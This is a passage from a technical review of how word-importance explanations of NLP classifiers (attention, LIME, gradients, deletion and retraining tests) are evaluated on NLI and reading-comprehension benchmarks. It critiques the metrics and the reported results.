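SE-NLI has the same problem with repeated facts as leave-one-out. If the two statements of a fact are far apart, no single run of words covers both, so the pair produces no training label.

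### Results on MNLI

Kim and colleagues collected their own annotations for MNLI, with 600 test pairs for each of the three kinds of word. They report mean average precision. For each pair, they compute the precision at the rank of every word that people marked, then average those values. If people marked two words and these rank first and third, the result is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.

| Method | Conflict | Match | Mismatch | Model runs per pair |
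|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.431 | 0.673 | 0.623 | – |
| Single-word deletion | 0.598 | 0.795 | 0.674 | 39.8 |
| LIME | 0.618 | 0.777 | 0.731 | 5,000 |
| Gradient | 0.733 | 0.793 | 0.761 | 1 |
| SE-NLI | 0.723 | 0.903 | 0.830 | 1 |

SE-NLI is clearly the best for match and mismatch. For conflict, the gradient is slightly ahead, although SE-NLI's top-ranked word was right more often (75% of the time, against 70.5% for the gradient). LIME never beat the gradient, and it did little better here than deleting one word at a time, which needs less than a hundredth as many runs.

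Kim and colleagues were surprised that SE-NLI agreed with people so much better than the deletions it learns from. Scoring words directly by the effect of deleting random runs of words got only 0.520 for conflict and 0.728 for match. Training on many pairs probably averages out the noise in individual deletions.

But BERT's general knowledge of language also seems to play a large part. In another experiment, a copy of BERT that had never learned NLI scored 0.640 for conflict, 0.890 for match and 0.791 for mismatch after training on the same labels. A network that started from random parameters scored only 0.544, 0.711 and 0.628.

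For match, the explanations from a network with no access to the classifier's internals were almost as plausible as SE-NLI's. The network learns which words usually matter in pairs like the one it sees. It can do well on average and still be wrong about an unusual prediction, and the user gets no warning because nobody tests the explanation by deleting words from the actual pair.

### When the best threshold marks every word

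Kim and colleagues also report results on e-SNLI, where they chose thresholds to maximize F1. Two of the recall values are suspicious:

| Explanation | Sentence | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on BERT | Premise | 1.000 | 0.376 | 0.547 |
| LIME on BERT | Hypothesis | 0.834 | 0.460 | 0.593 |
| SE-NLI | Premise | 0.726 | 0.525 | 0.609 |
| SE-NLI | Hypothesis | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.660 |

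A recall of 1.000 almost certainly means that the threshold was so low that the method selected every word. If so, the precision is the share of words that people marked, which is 37.6% in the premise and 49.2% in the hypothesis. Selecting every word then gives F1 scores of 0.547 and 0.660, the same values as in the table. SE-NLI's hypothesis score, although the highest, therefore doesn't show whether the method can identify the words that matter. LIME's hypothesis score is lower than the score from selecting every word. Only SE-NLI's premise score is higher than that, by six points.

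These shares are far higher than the 18.5% and 35.2% in the study by Thorne and colleagues, whose results Kim and colleagues copy into the same table. Leaving out neutral pairs, which have no marked premise words, could raise 18.5% to about 28%, but that would explain only half of the gap. Whatever the cause, the scores are not comparable. LIME's premise F1 of 53.7 on the LSTM is 22 points better than marking every word if the share is 18.5%, but a point worse if it is the higher figure.

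The copied rows could mislead readers in two other ways. They list LIME's premise precision as 0.656 instead of 0.606, and the row for "thresholded attention" is the version with all three regularizers. Readers who mistake that row for plain attention will overestimate plain attention's hypothesis F1 by 18 points.

### Right answers for bad reasons

Even when calculated correctly, these scores compare an explanation with people's reasons for the correct label, and a model can base its prediction on something else. Camburu and colleagues point out that a model given only the hypothesis can get 67% of SNLI's labels right. It can do this because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions.

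For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", people would probably mark "swims" and "sleeping". If a model predicts contradiction just because the hypothesis contains "sleeping", a faithful explanation marks only that word. The explanation then gets an F1 of 0 for the premise, and a researcher could easily blame it for the model's flaw. It gets a perfect score for the hypothesis, although the model's reason is just as bad. Highlights record which words matter to people, but not how the words should combine.

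In the cello example, too, a faithful explanation might mainly mark the words that the two sentences share, which the e-SNLI workers were told to ignore.

### Training attention to match people

If attention doesn't match people's highlights, one can train it to do so. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, added a second term to BERT's training loss:

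(λ / H) · Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕ(i) − d(i))²

Here aₕ(i) is the weight that head *h* in the last layer gives to word *i* when it updates the vector that BERT uses for classification. The target d(i) is 1/k for each of the *k* words that people marked and 0 for all others. H is the number of heads trained this way. Training three of the twelve heads worked best.

Before this training, almost no premise word had an attention weight above the threshold, so the premise F1 was only 0.03 out of 100. Attention fell most often on full stops. After training, the premise F1 was 56.9, and the hypothesis F1 had risen from 49.8 to 69.1. Stacey and colleagues present the hypothesis score as 3.1 points better than the best earlier result, but that result, SE-NLI's 66.0, is the score for marking every word.

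The highlights also made the model slightly more accurate. Accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.2% on SNLI, and from about 72.4% to 73.3% on MNLI, which the model was not trained on. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within each sentence, accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.5%, so the information about specific words helps.

Training a model's attention to match the words people marked as important may not make the model base its decisions on those words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this on film reviews in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* by training attention in the top layer and then applying other attribution methods to the same model. The plausibility score for top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6, while the score for a gradient-based method went from 50.7 to 50.6 and the score for attention rollout, which combines all layers, stayed at 27.9.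 One of the other methods rose by 5.5 points, but overall there was little sign that the model had changed which words it used. By the top layer, each vector already contains information from the whole text, so the attention weights there can shift to plausible words while the layers below work much as before.

When Ferreira and colleagues instead trained attention rollout and forced its mismatch with people's highlights to be very small, the model changed more deeply and every attribution method became more plausible. But the model's F1 on its own test set fell from 94.4 to 91.1, and it also did worse on reviews from other sources. These experiments cover only sentiment, where the marked words are often just "good" or "awful". NLI might respond differently, since its labels depend on relations between words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) adds that accuracy may drop after such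 training because the highlights steer a model away from shortcuts that worked only on its own dataset.

*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) compares several ways of making attention more plausible in LSTM models, including models for NLI. Training directly on people's highlights made attention cover more of the marked words, but also more unmarked ones. Plausible attention was harder to get with every technique when the encoder had three or five LSTM layers instead of one.

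### Reading comprehension

Fewer comparisons exist for reading comprehension, and their results are less favorable to LIME. On MultiRC, where answering a question requires several sentences of the passage, DeYoung and colleagues measured 0.244 for attention, 0.224 for gradients, 0.208 for LIME and 0.186 for random scores. None of the three methods scored far above random.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, attention scored 0.525 and the other methods about 0.07, probably because almost all the attention weights were tied. If all words have the same score, the precision-recall curve has only two points, and a straight line between them gives an area of (1 + b) / 2, where *b* is the share of marked words. On BoolQ, *b* is about 0.07, which gives an area of 0.54. On another dataset of very long documents, the formula gives 0.507, and attention scored 0.506.

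In *Unsupervised Explanation Generation for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020) had people grade explanations instead of marking words in advance. Their method, recursive dynamic gating (RDG), trains two versions of a transformer together. The teacher reads the full passage and chooses among the possible answers. The student has to reach similar results while a gate between 0 and 1 shrinks the vector of each passage word at every layer, a gradual form of deletion. A penalty pushes the student to concentrate on few words. If *k* of *n* gates were 1 and the rest 0, the penalty would be √(k/n). Without the penalty, most gates stayed at 1 and provided no explanation.

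Graders compared RDG's gates with attention weights averaged over all heads, using 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. They saw the ten highest-scoring words, each with two words of context on either side. They rated 80% of RDG's explanations as acceptable or excellent, against 18% for attention. For a question about where we can find water, RDG's extract included "water is found almost everywhere". For this question and others, attention produced fragments from the beginning and end of the passage.

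The difference is large, but averaged attention is a weak baseline, and the test included neither LIME nor simple deletion. RDG also smooths its gates over neighboring words, so the selected words tend to form readable phrases, which graders like whether or not the model used them. A more serious problem for faithfulness is that the answer comes from the teacher and the explanation from the student. The student was right on 66.8% of RACE test questions and the teacher on 71.4%, so they must sometimes disagree. Cui and colleagues did not test whether the teacher depends on the words that the student keeps.

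They also checked whether the explanations for the correct answer were reasonable on 100 questions that the model got wrong. RDG's explanations were reasonable 56% of the time, and attention's 18%. These explanations are for an answer that the model didn't choose, so they can't show why it chose the one it did.

The same problem can arise when researchers ask a large language model to list the important words. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) compares such lists with attribution methods on e-SNLI and other datasets. One of the prompts it uses to measure agreement with people gives the model the correct label and asks for the words that support it. When the model would have chosen a different label, the score measures how well it can justify the label it was given, rather than its own choice.

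## Deletion tests and their unnatural inputs

Since people's highlights can't show which words a model used, researchers also test explanations by deleting the highest-ranked words, or all the others, and measuring how the prediction changes. Attention did much worse than LIME in the best-known benchmark of this kind. But deletion leaves broken text unlike anything in most models' training data, and LIME also works by deleting words. Researchers have tried to correct for both problems, and attention came first on NLI in one of the corrected tests.

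### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

In the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues test a rationale by deleting it and by deleting everything else. If m(x) is the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full input x, and r is the rationale, the two scores are

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. The repeating and split contracts show why both scores are necessary. In the repeating contract, either of two sentences is enough to give "three months" a probability of 0.9, while in the split contract it takes both. Without them the probability is 0.1. If the other sentences have no effect, the scores are:

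| Rationale | Repeating contract: comprehensiveness | Repeating contract: sufficiency | Split contract: comprehensiveness | Split contract: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the sentences | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both sentences | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

One sentence of the repeating contract is sufficient but has low comprehensiveness, because deleting it leaves the other copy of the fact. One sentence of the split contract has high comprehensiveness but is not sufficient on its own.

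Attribution methods score every word instead of selecting a rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn and average the results. e-SNLI texts have only 16 tokens on average, so 1% and 5% of a text that length are both less than one word, and the scores depend partly on rounding.

The table gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second. FEVER is a dataset of claims to check against source texts, a task close to NLI.

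| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |

LIME is best on both scores for all four datasets. Attention has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on every dataset, barely above random scores on MultiRC and FEVER. Its sufficiency is slightly better than that of gradients on three datasets, but it is worse than random on e-SNLI, where keeping the words with the most attention left the model less confident than keeping randomly chosen words.

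The BoolQ row deserves little weight. The passages were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used a weaker model, whose F1 was only 0.47 on yes-or-no questions.

LIME has an advantage in this test because it also uses deletion. But that can't fully explain attention's poor comprehensiveness, since gradients involve no deletion and still did better than attention.

The negative sufficiency scores are odd because they mean that, on MultiRC, the model was on average more confident with only a few words chosen by LIME than with the full passage. Either the rest of the passage was distracting, or the model becomes confident on fragments that contain too little evidence to justify an answer.

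### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues had already found the second problem by deleting the words that seemed least important. Their method, input reduction, works as follows:

1. Estimate the importance of every word from the gradient.
2. Delete the least important word and run the model again.
3. Repeat until a deletion would change the model's answer.

If importance scores work as people expect, the words left after deletion should be the ones that justify the answer. To find the shortest versions, Feng and colleagues also searched over several deletion orders, choosing among up to five of the least important words at each step. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and only the hypothesis in SNLI.

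SQuAD questions shrank to 2.3 words on average and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5. The method preserves the model's answer by design but doesn't require its confidence to stay high, yet confidence fell only slightly. Feng and colleagues reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The model labelled the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction, and kept that label when the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", which the premise clearly entails.

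Unlike the models, people often failed on the reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the models had got right and gave the original and reduced versions to different groups of crowdworkers. On SQuAD, people's F1 was 80.6 with the original questions and 31.7 with the reduced ones. On SNLI entailment pairs, their accuracy was 76.4% with the original hypotheses and 27.7% with the reduced ones, below the 33% expected from guessing. They may have chosen "neutral" when a hypothesis contained too little information, which would also explain why their accuracy on neutral pairs hardly fell (from 55.4% to 52.7%).

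One SQuAD example shows the process step by step. The passage reports that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and that the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The model gives one probability for the start of its answer, "Stanford University", and one for the end:

| Question | Start | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
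| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

"Broncos" is the first word removed, because it ranks as the least important word by gradient. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, yet the model is as confident as before, with a leave-one-out score for "Broncos" of about −0.01.

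Feng and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the model, not the explanation. The score correctly indicates that deleting "Broncos" makes no difference, which would tell a user something worrying about the model. But the score doesn't show that the model ignores team names. A natural question, such as where the Panthers practiced, would test that. If the answer changed to San Jose State, the model would be using the team name when the question includes one and guessing when it doesn't.

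Importance scores can also change abruptly as words are deleted. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted, a change that a heat map of the original question does not show.

Feng and colleagues attribute the results mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards high confidence on normal examples without ever rewarding low confidence on nonsense. Ordinary overfitting doesn't seem to be the cause, because versions of the SQuAD model from earlier in training gave similar results.

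Feng and colleagues also gave 150 reduced SNLI pairs to a second network, the decomposable attention model, which made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time. Both models had probably learned the same associations between single words and labels from SNLI, such as the one between "sleeping" and contradiction.

To make the models less sure about fragments, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned them to maximize

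Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(x̃))

The first sum runs over normal examples x with correct answer y, and rewards a high probability for that answer. The second runs over reduced examples x̃, and rewards a high entropy H of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The constant λ, which sets the weight of the second sum, was 0.001 for both datasets.

Accuracy on normal examples rose from 77.4% to 78.0% on SQuAD and stayed at 85.7% on SNLI. The reduced questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and the reduced hypotheses from 1.5 to 2.2. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened examples of the same length brought no improvement.

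Feng and colleagues then repeated the experiments with people. They also asked people whether they preferred the version shortened by input reduction or one of the same length with random deletions.

| | People's score, before fine-tuning | After | Preferred to random deletions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 31.7 | 51.6 | 53.7% | 62.8% |
| SNLI, entailment | 27.7 | 32.4 | 42.3% | 50.6% |
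| SNLI, neutral | 52.7 | 50.5 | 50.6% | 58.9% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 60.6 | 63.9 | 49.9% | 56.9% |

The improvement is substantial on SQuAD but small on SNLI. For entailment pairs, people still did no better than guessing, and they did not prefer the reduced hypotheses to random ones.

### What goes wrong on out-of-distribution inputs

A sentence with half its words missing is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the examples the model was trained on. Even a small change can have this effect. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example of the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun". Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability of a positive label from 0.979 to 0.890, while replacing it with the word "a" lowered it only to 0.977. The comma therefore gets a sizeable importance score,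 although the drop probably came from the strange token rather than the missing comma.

A common version of the objection is that a drop in probability could reflect either the missing information or the strange input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, don't find this convincing for a single trained model, because deleting the words is clearly what changed its output. Training on such inputs might lead to a different response, but it would also produce a different model.

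Hase and colleagues argue that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its training data. On an input unlike any of that data, the output also depends on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. They imagine a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. Two training runs might both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive, while one happens to give the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9. The importance of "excellent" would then be 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

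The problem grows with the number of deletions. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy BERT models lose when words are deleted from their inputs. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC, while deleting about half the words, as in LIME's samples, lowered it by 25.7 and 17.9 points. Some of this loss comes from missing information, since nobody could label every pair correctly from half the words. Still, the figures suggest that unnatural input is a bigger concern for LIME and sufficiency tests than for leave-one-out.

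### Averaging over likely replacements

Kim and colleagues (a different team from the one behind SE-NLI) proposed replacing a word with other words that fit the context, instead of deleting it. Their method, input marginalization, masks word *i* and has BERT estimate the probability of every word *w* that could fill the gap. It then averages the model's outputs over these replacements:

p(y | x without i) = Σ p(w | rest of the text) · p(y | x with w in place of i)

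The importance score is the difference in log-odds between the original prediction and this average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, but leaving out those with a probability below 0.00001 gave almost identical scores. That still left an average of 791 replacements per word, so a 20-word sentence would need about 16,000 runs, three times LIME's default.

To test input marginalization, Kim and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the words in each of 700 film reviews, starting with the most important, and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A smaller area is better because it means confidence fell faster. Input marginalization scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for replacing words with padding and 0.517 for replacing them with a token for unknown words. They reported no such scores for NLI, only examples and the finding that hypothesis words had attribution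 scores twice as high as those of premise words. Their SNLI model was also weak, with an accuracy of 63%. They did not compare input marginalization with attention.

Pham and colleagues reproduced the result on film reviews but found a flaw in the method. In one contradiction from e-SNLI, the premise is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" and the hypothesis is about preparing cars for racing. When "balloons" is masked, BERT gives "balloons" a probability of 0.963. The average in the formula is therefore almost entirely the original prediction and can differ from it by at most 0.037, however much the model relies on the word. "Hot" and "air" are even more predictable. All three words kept scores near zero even when Pham and colleagues replaced the model's last layer with random numbers. BERT predicts the masked word correctly 60% of the time on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC,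 so the flaw affects a large share of words.

Leave-one-out with plain deletion also matched people's highlights better than input marginalization did, with an F1 of 0.54 versus 0.52 on e-SNLI and 0.23 versus 0.09 on MultiRC. Pham and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence for preferring input marginalization to leave-one-out.

Natural replacements helped slightly more when many words were missing. On film reviews, a version of LIME that filled in missing words with BERT's suggestions did a little better than ordinary LIME in tests that retrained the model, but its explanations did not agree better with people's.

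### Masking words and retraining

Another remedy is to train a model on texts with missing words before testing it on them. In a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", researchers remove from every example in a dataset the words ranked most important by an explanation method, train a new model on what is left and measure its accuracy. If those words are important, accuracy should fall further than after removing random words.

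Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, point out that repeated information can make this test unreliable. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", an explanation might correctly identify "great" as the word the model relied on. If "great" is removed, a new model can learn to use "liked" and be just as accurate. Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks 10% of the words, retrains the model, recalculates the importance scores on the masked texts, and masks the next 10%. If the retrained model relies on "liked", a faithful explanation should then rank it first.

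They summarize the results as

score = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked)

where each curve shows accuracy as masking increases. If accuracy averaged 70% with random masking and 60% with masking guided by an explanation, and was 50% with everything masked, the score would be (70 − 60) / (70 − 50), or 50%. An explanation no better than random scores zero.

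The table shows their results for the same kind of LSTM that Jain and Wallace had used:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI, one sentence | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI, two sentences | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI, three sentences | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention comes first on SNLI by a wide margin. It also scores highest on two of the three bAbI tasks, though its lead over the gradient there is within the margin of error. These results differ sharply from ERASER's, but the two studies used different models, and this one didn't include LIME or leave-one-out.

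The scores depend heavily on the model. For RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, integrated gradients had the best score on SNLI (56.7), although it had the worst for the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues left attention out of the RoBERTa tests because no single way exists to turn a transformer's attention weights into word scores. They conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so nobody can recommend one method for every case.

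One drawback of retraining is that masking can leak the label. If "bad" is masked only in negative reviews, the retrained model can learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

A more serious drawback is that the model being tested is not the one that made the original predictions. Suppose a model recognizes contradictions only by shared words and ignores opposites such as "closes" and "open". A faithful explanation leaves those opposites unmarked, so they stay in the text. A new model can learn to use them and keep its accuracy high, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score. Recursive ROAR therefore shows which words are useful for learning the task, which may differ from the words a particular model uses.

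For SNLI, the test also masked only premise words, because this LSTM had no attention weights for the hypothesis. So the test doesn't show whether any of the methods can find the important words in a hypothesis.

### Training one model to handle gaps

Hase and colleagues avoid switching models by including incomplete texts in the original training. They add a second copy of each example, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but made the models more robust to missing words, by up to 22.9 points.

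Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from the input of ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, on SNLI and film reviews. Each method removed the same random words, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. The best two were replacing words with a mask token and blocking all attention to them. Averaging over replacement words suggested by BERT was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. Kim and colleagues had limited their test to 20% of the words because BERT's suggestions get worse as more of a sentence disappears, whereas Hase and colleagues removed up to 80%. When the models had been trained on incomplete texts, the method of removal hardly mattered.

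Once deletion scores are meaningful, a method can search directly for the words that give the best score. Hase and colleagues' parallel local search starts from ten random word sets of the allowed size. It repeatedly makes a small change to each set and keeps the change if the score improves. For a fair comparison, every method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation. The table gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency in percentage points, for ordinary models and for models trained on incomplete texts.

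| Dataset | Method | Ordinary: comprehensiveness | Ordinary: sufficiency | Trained on gaps: comprehensiveness | Trained on gaps: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | LIME | 82.2 | 20.0 | 75.3 | 27.1 |
| SNLI | Local search | 88.0 | −1.7 | 86.2 | 14.2 |
| MultiRC | LIME | 39.8 | −5.2 | 28.6 | −5.9 |
| MultiRC | Local search | 40.0 | −10.2 | 27.0 | −9.8 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 52.0 | 2.2 | 36.3 | −1.6 |
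| BoolQ | Local search | 72.8 | −1.2 | 47.8 | −3.5 |
| FEVER | LIME | 33.9 | −0.2 | 22.1 | 0.4 |
| FEVER | Local search | 37.7 | −2.0 | 24.1 | −3.7 |

Local search beat LIME in almost every comparison. But trying random sets of words and keeping the best one also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so LIME is not hard to beat on this measure. The study did not test attention weights.

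In the SNLI rows, the search almost always finds a few words that keep an ordinary model's prediction at full confidence. For a model trained on incomplete texts, even the best fragments lower confidence by 14 points. Many of the "sufficient" explanations of ordinary models thus seem to exist only because these models are too confident on fragments, a problem input reduction had already shown. Hase and colleagues warn that better explanation scores are not a reason to prefer ordinary models.

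Like the entropy fine-tuning that Feng and colleagues used, Hase and colleagues' training adds shortened examples. But it teaches a model to make the best guess that a fragment allows, rather than to be unsure about it. If "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions, a model trained this way should still predict contradiction from that word alone. The model has then learned the prediction from data, but a reader may find it just as unconvincing.

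Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar procedure with a wider masking range, leaving half of each training batch intact and masking between 0 and 100% of the words in the other half. RoBERTa models trained this way lost no accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets. They also tested whether masked inputs were still unusual for the model by comparing its internal activations with those on randomly masked validation examples. Only the models trained with masks passed this test consistently.

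They then masked the most important words step by step, as in Recursive ROAR but without retraining. Methods that work by masking words came out as the most faithful, which Madsen and colleagues say is to be expected. Part of the advantage comes from distinguishing words that support the answer from words that count against it. On the two-sentence bAbI task, leave-one-out scored 136 with this distinction and 96.3 without it, the same as the plain gradient. (Scores above 100 are possible because masking only the supporting words can push a model towards a wrong answer.) The nine methods in this study did not include attention.

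### Do deletion tests favor deletion methods?

Pham and colleagues demonstrated the circularity by scoring the same explanations of a BERT model on e-SNLI with two tests, one that deletes the highest-ranked words and one that replaces them with BERT's suggestions. Both tests measure the area under the confidence curve, and a smaller area indicates a better explanation.

| Test | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization |
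|---|---|---|
| Deletes words | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| Replaces words using BERT | 0.333 | 0.282 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way the method does. Kim and colleagues reported their success on a test of the second kind. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, accept the circularity. If a good explanation is one that scores high on a deletion test, they argue, researchers should search for the explanation with the highest score instead of inventing methods and hoping they score well. Some tests don't require a search. Zhou and Shah prove that no method can beat leave-one-out when the test measures how often deleting the top word changes the label, or how well a ranking matches the effects of single deletions. Jain and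 Wallace's comparison of attention with leave-one-out is a test of the second type, so leave-one-out would have scored perfectly by definition.

Zhou and Shah use a beam search for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On film reviews, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. LIME reached 0.682 and 0.033 and took slightly longer.

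Such a search might score well on the deletion test without finding words that matter in any other sense. To check, Zhou and Shah assigned random labels to reviews and inserted words that revealed the labels, such as "terrible" or "excellent". A model trained on these reviews can be accurate only by using the inserted words, so the right explanation is known without any deletion test. The beam search, LIME and leave-one-out all found the inserted words every time, while gradients found 91% of them.

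The results were less clear when the clue was harder to isolate. When Zhou and Shah inserted whole sentences, LIME and leave-one-out each found 72% of the words, gradients 70% and the beam search 67%. When they changed common words throughout the review, leave-one-out found only 40%, fewer than gradients (50%). Deletion methods can do well on a test that doesn't involve deletion, but their large advantage on deletion tests doesn't reliably extend to other tests. These experiments covered only sentiment and did not include attention. A planted word is also a simpler clue than the relation between "closes" and "open".

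Zhou and Shah conclude that an explanation should be judged by its usefulness, for example in helping people find a model's flaws. If a user wants to know what a model would predict without a certain sentence, deleting the sentence answers the question directly, and circularity isn't a problem. Circularity becomes a problem when researchers use deletion scores to show that a method reveals a model's reasoning in general.

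### Recent versions of the tests

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still widely used, according to *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models. Some recent studies remove words partially rather than completely. *Noiser* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for large language models, argues that the usual tests treat all selected words alike, even when one scores much higher than the others. It instead uses "soft" versions of both scores, which randomly set parts of each word's vector to zero.

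*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes the same procedure as a way to keep test inputs closer to real ones. For a word with an importance of 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps each number in the word's vector with a probability of 0.8, and the comprehensiveness test keeps it with a probability of 0.2. Some information about every word therefore remains. But partly erased vectors don't occur in ordinary training either, so the soft scores can at best reduce the out-of-distribution problem.

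Deletion tests may also remove more words for an explanation that selects pairs or phrases than for one that selects single words, which makes the two hard to compare. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore gives every method the same number of distinct tokens to delete or keep. It counts how often the predicted label changes instead of measuring the drop in probability. The resulting scores are easy to interpret but miss changes in probability that don't change the label.

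Similar tests now exist for the written reasoning of language models. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) blocks the model's attention to parts of the text and measures how much the probabilities of its answers change. The paper tests this and other measures on two models, one of which was predicted to score higher. The blocking-based measure of whether the reasoning is necessary for the answer distinguished the models but ranked them in the wrong order. Gradient-based measures ranked them correctly, and the paper uses those as its main evidence.

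## Predicting a model's answers on realistic edited texts

Replacing "documentary" with "romance" in a passage leaves text that reads normally, whereas deletion tests produce broken text. Ye and colleagues used realistic edits like this to test explanations of reading comprehension models. They explained the model's answer on the original text, then checked whether the explanation predicted its answers on edited versions. A method that scores links between pairs of words did best. However, two of the three test sets had only 50 questions, and they evaluated each method at the decision threshold that worked best for it.

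### Two documentaries

One HotpotQA question asks whether two films are both documentaries. The passage describes each as a documentary, and a RoBERTa model correctly answers "yes". Integrated gradients and DiffMask, which score individual words, give high scores to the two occurrences of "documentary" in the passage. Most readers would conclude that the model compared the two descriptions.

To test this conclusion, Ye and colleagues replaced the first "documentary" with "romance", then the second, then both. The right answer to each edited version is "no", but the model answered "yes" every time. Their own method, LATATTR, had attributed the original answer mainly to links with words in the question and very little to links involving "documentary". Its explanation looked less sensible than the other two, but only it fitted the model's behavior.

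The high word scores may still be correct in a narrower sense, because integrated gradients compare the text with a baseline of mask or padding tokens. Blanking out "documentary" could change the answer even though replacing it with "romance" doesn't.

### From a hypothesis to a prediction

The general procedure has three steps:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as "it compares the types of the two films".
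2. Write natural edits of an example, run the model on them, and record whether the hypothesis holds.
3. Add up the explanation's scores for the relevant words in the original example. Predict whether the hypothesis holds from whether the total is above a threshold.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes this kind of test, counterfactual simulation, from forward simulation, where the task is to predict the model's output on the same input that the explanation is about. Forward simulation is easier to pass for the wrong reason because the explanation can reveal the output.

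Ye and colleagues applied the procedure to three sets of questions:

- **Yes-or-no comparisons from HotpotQA**, such as whether two astronauts are both from Germany. The edits swap the relevant words in the passage ("French" and "German"), which gives four versions of each of 50 examples. The model's answer changed in at least one version for 52% of the examples.
- **Bridge questions from HotpotQA**, which have a main part and a second part that identifies who or what the main part is about. Two of the researchers each added a sentence that answers only the main part, giving three versions of each of 50 examples. These sentences changed the model's answer for 56% of the examples.
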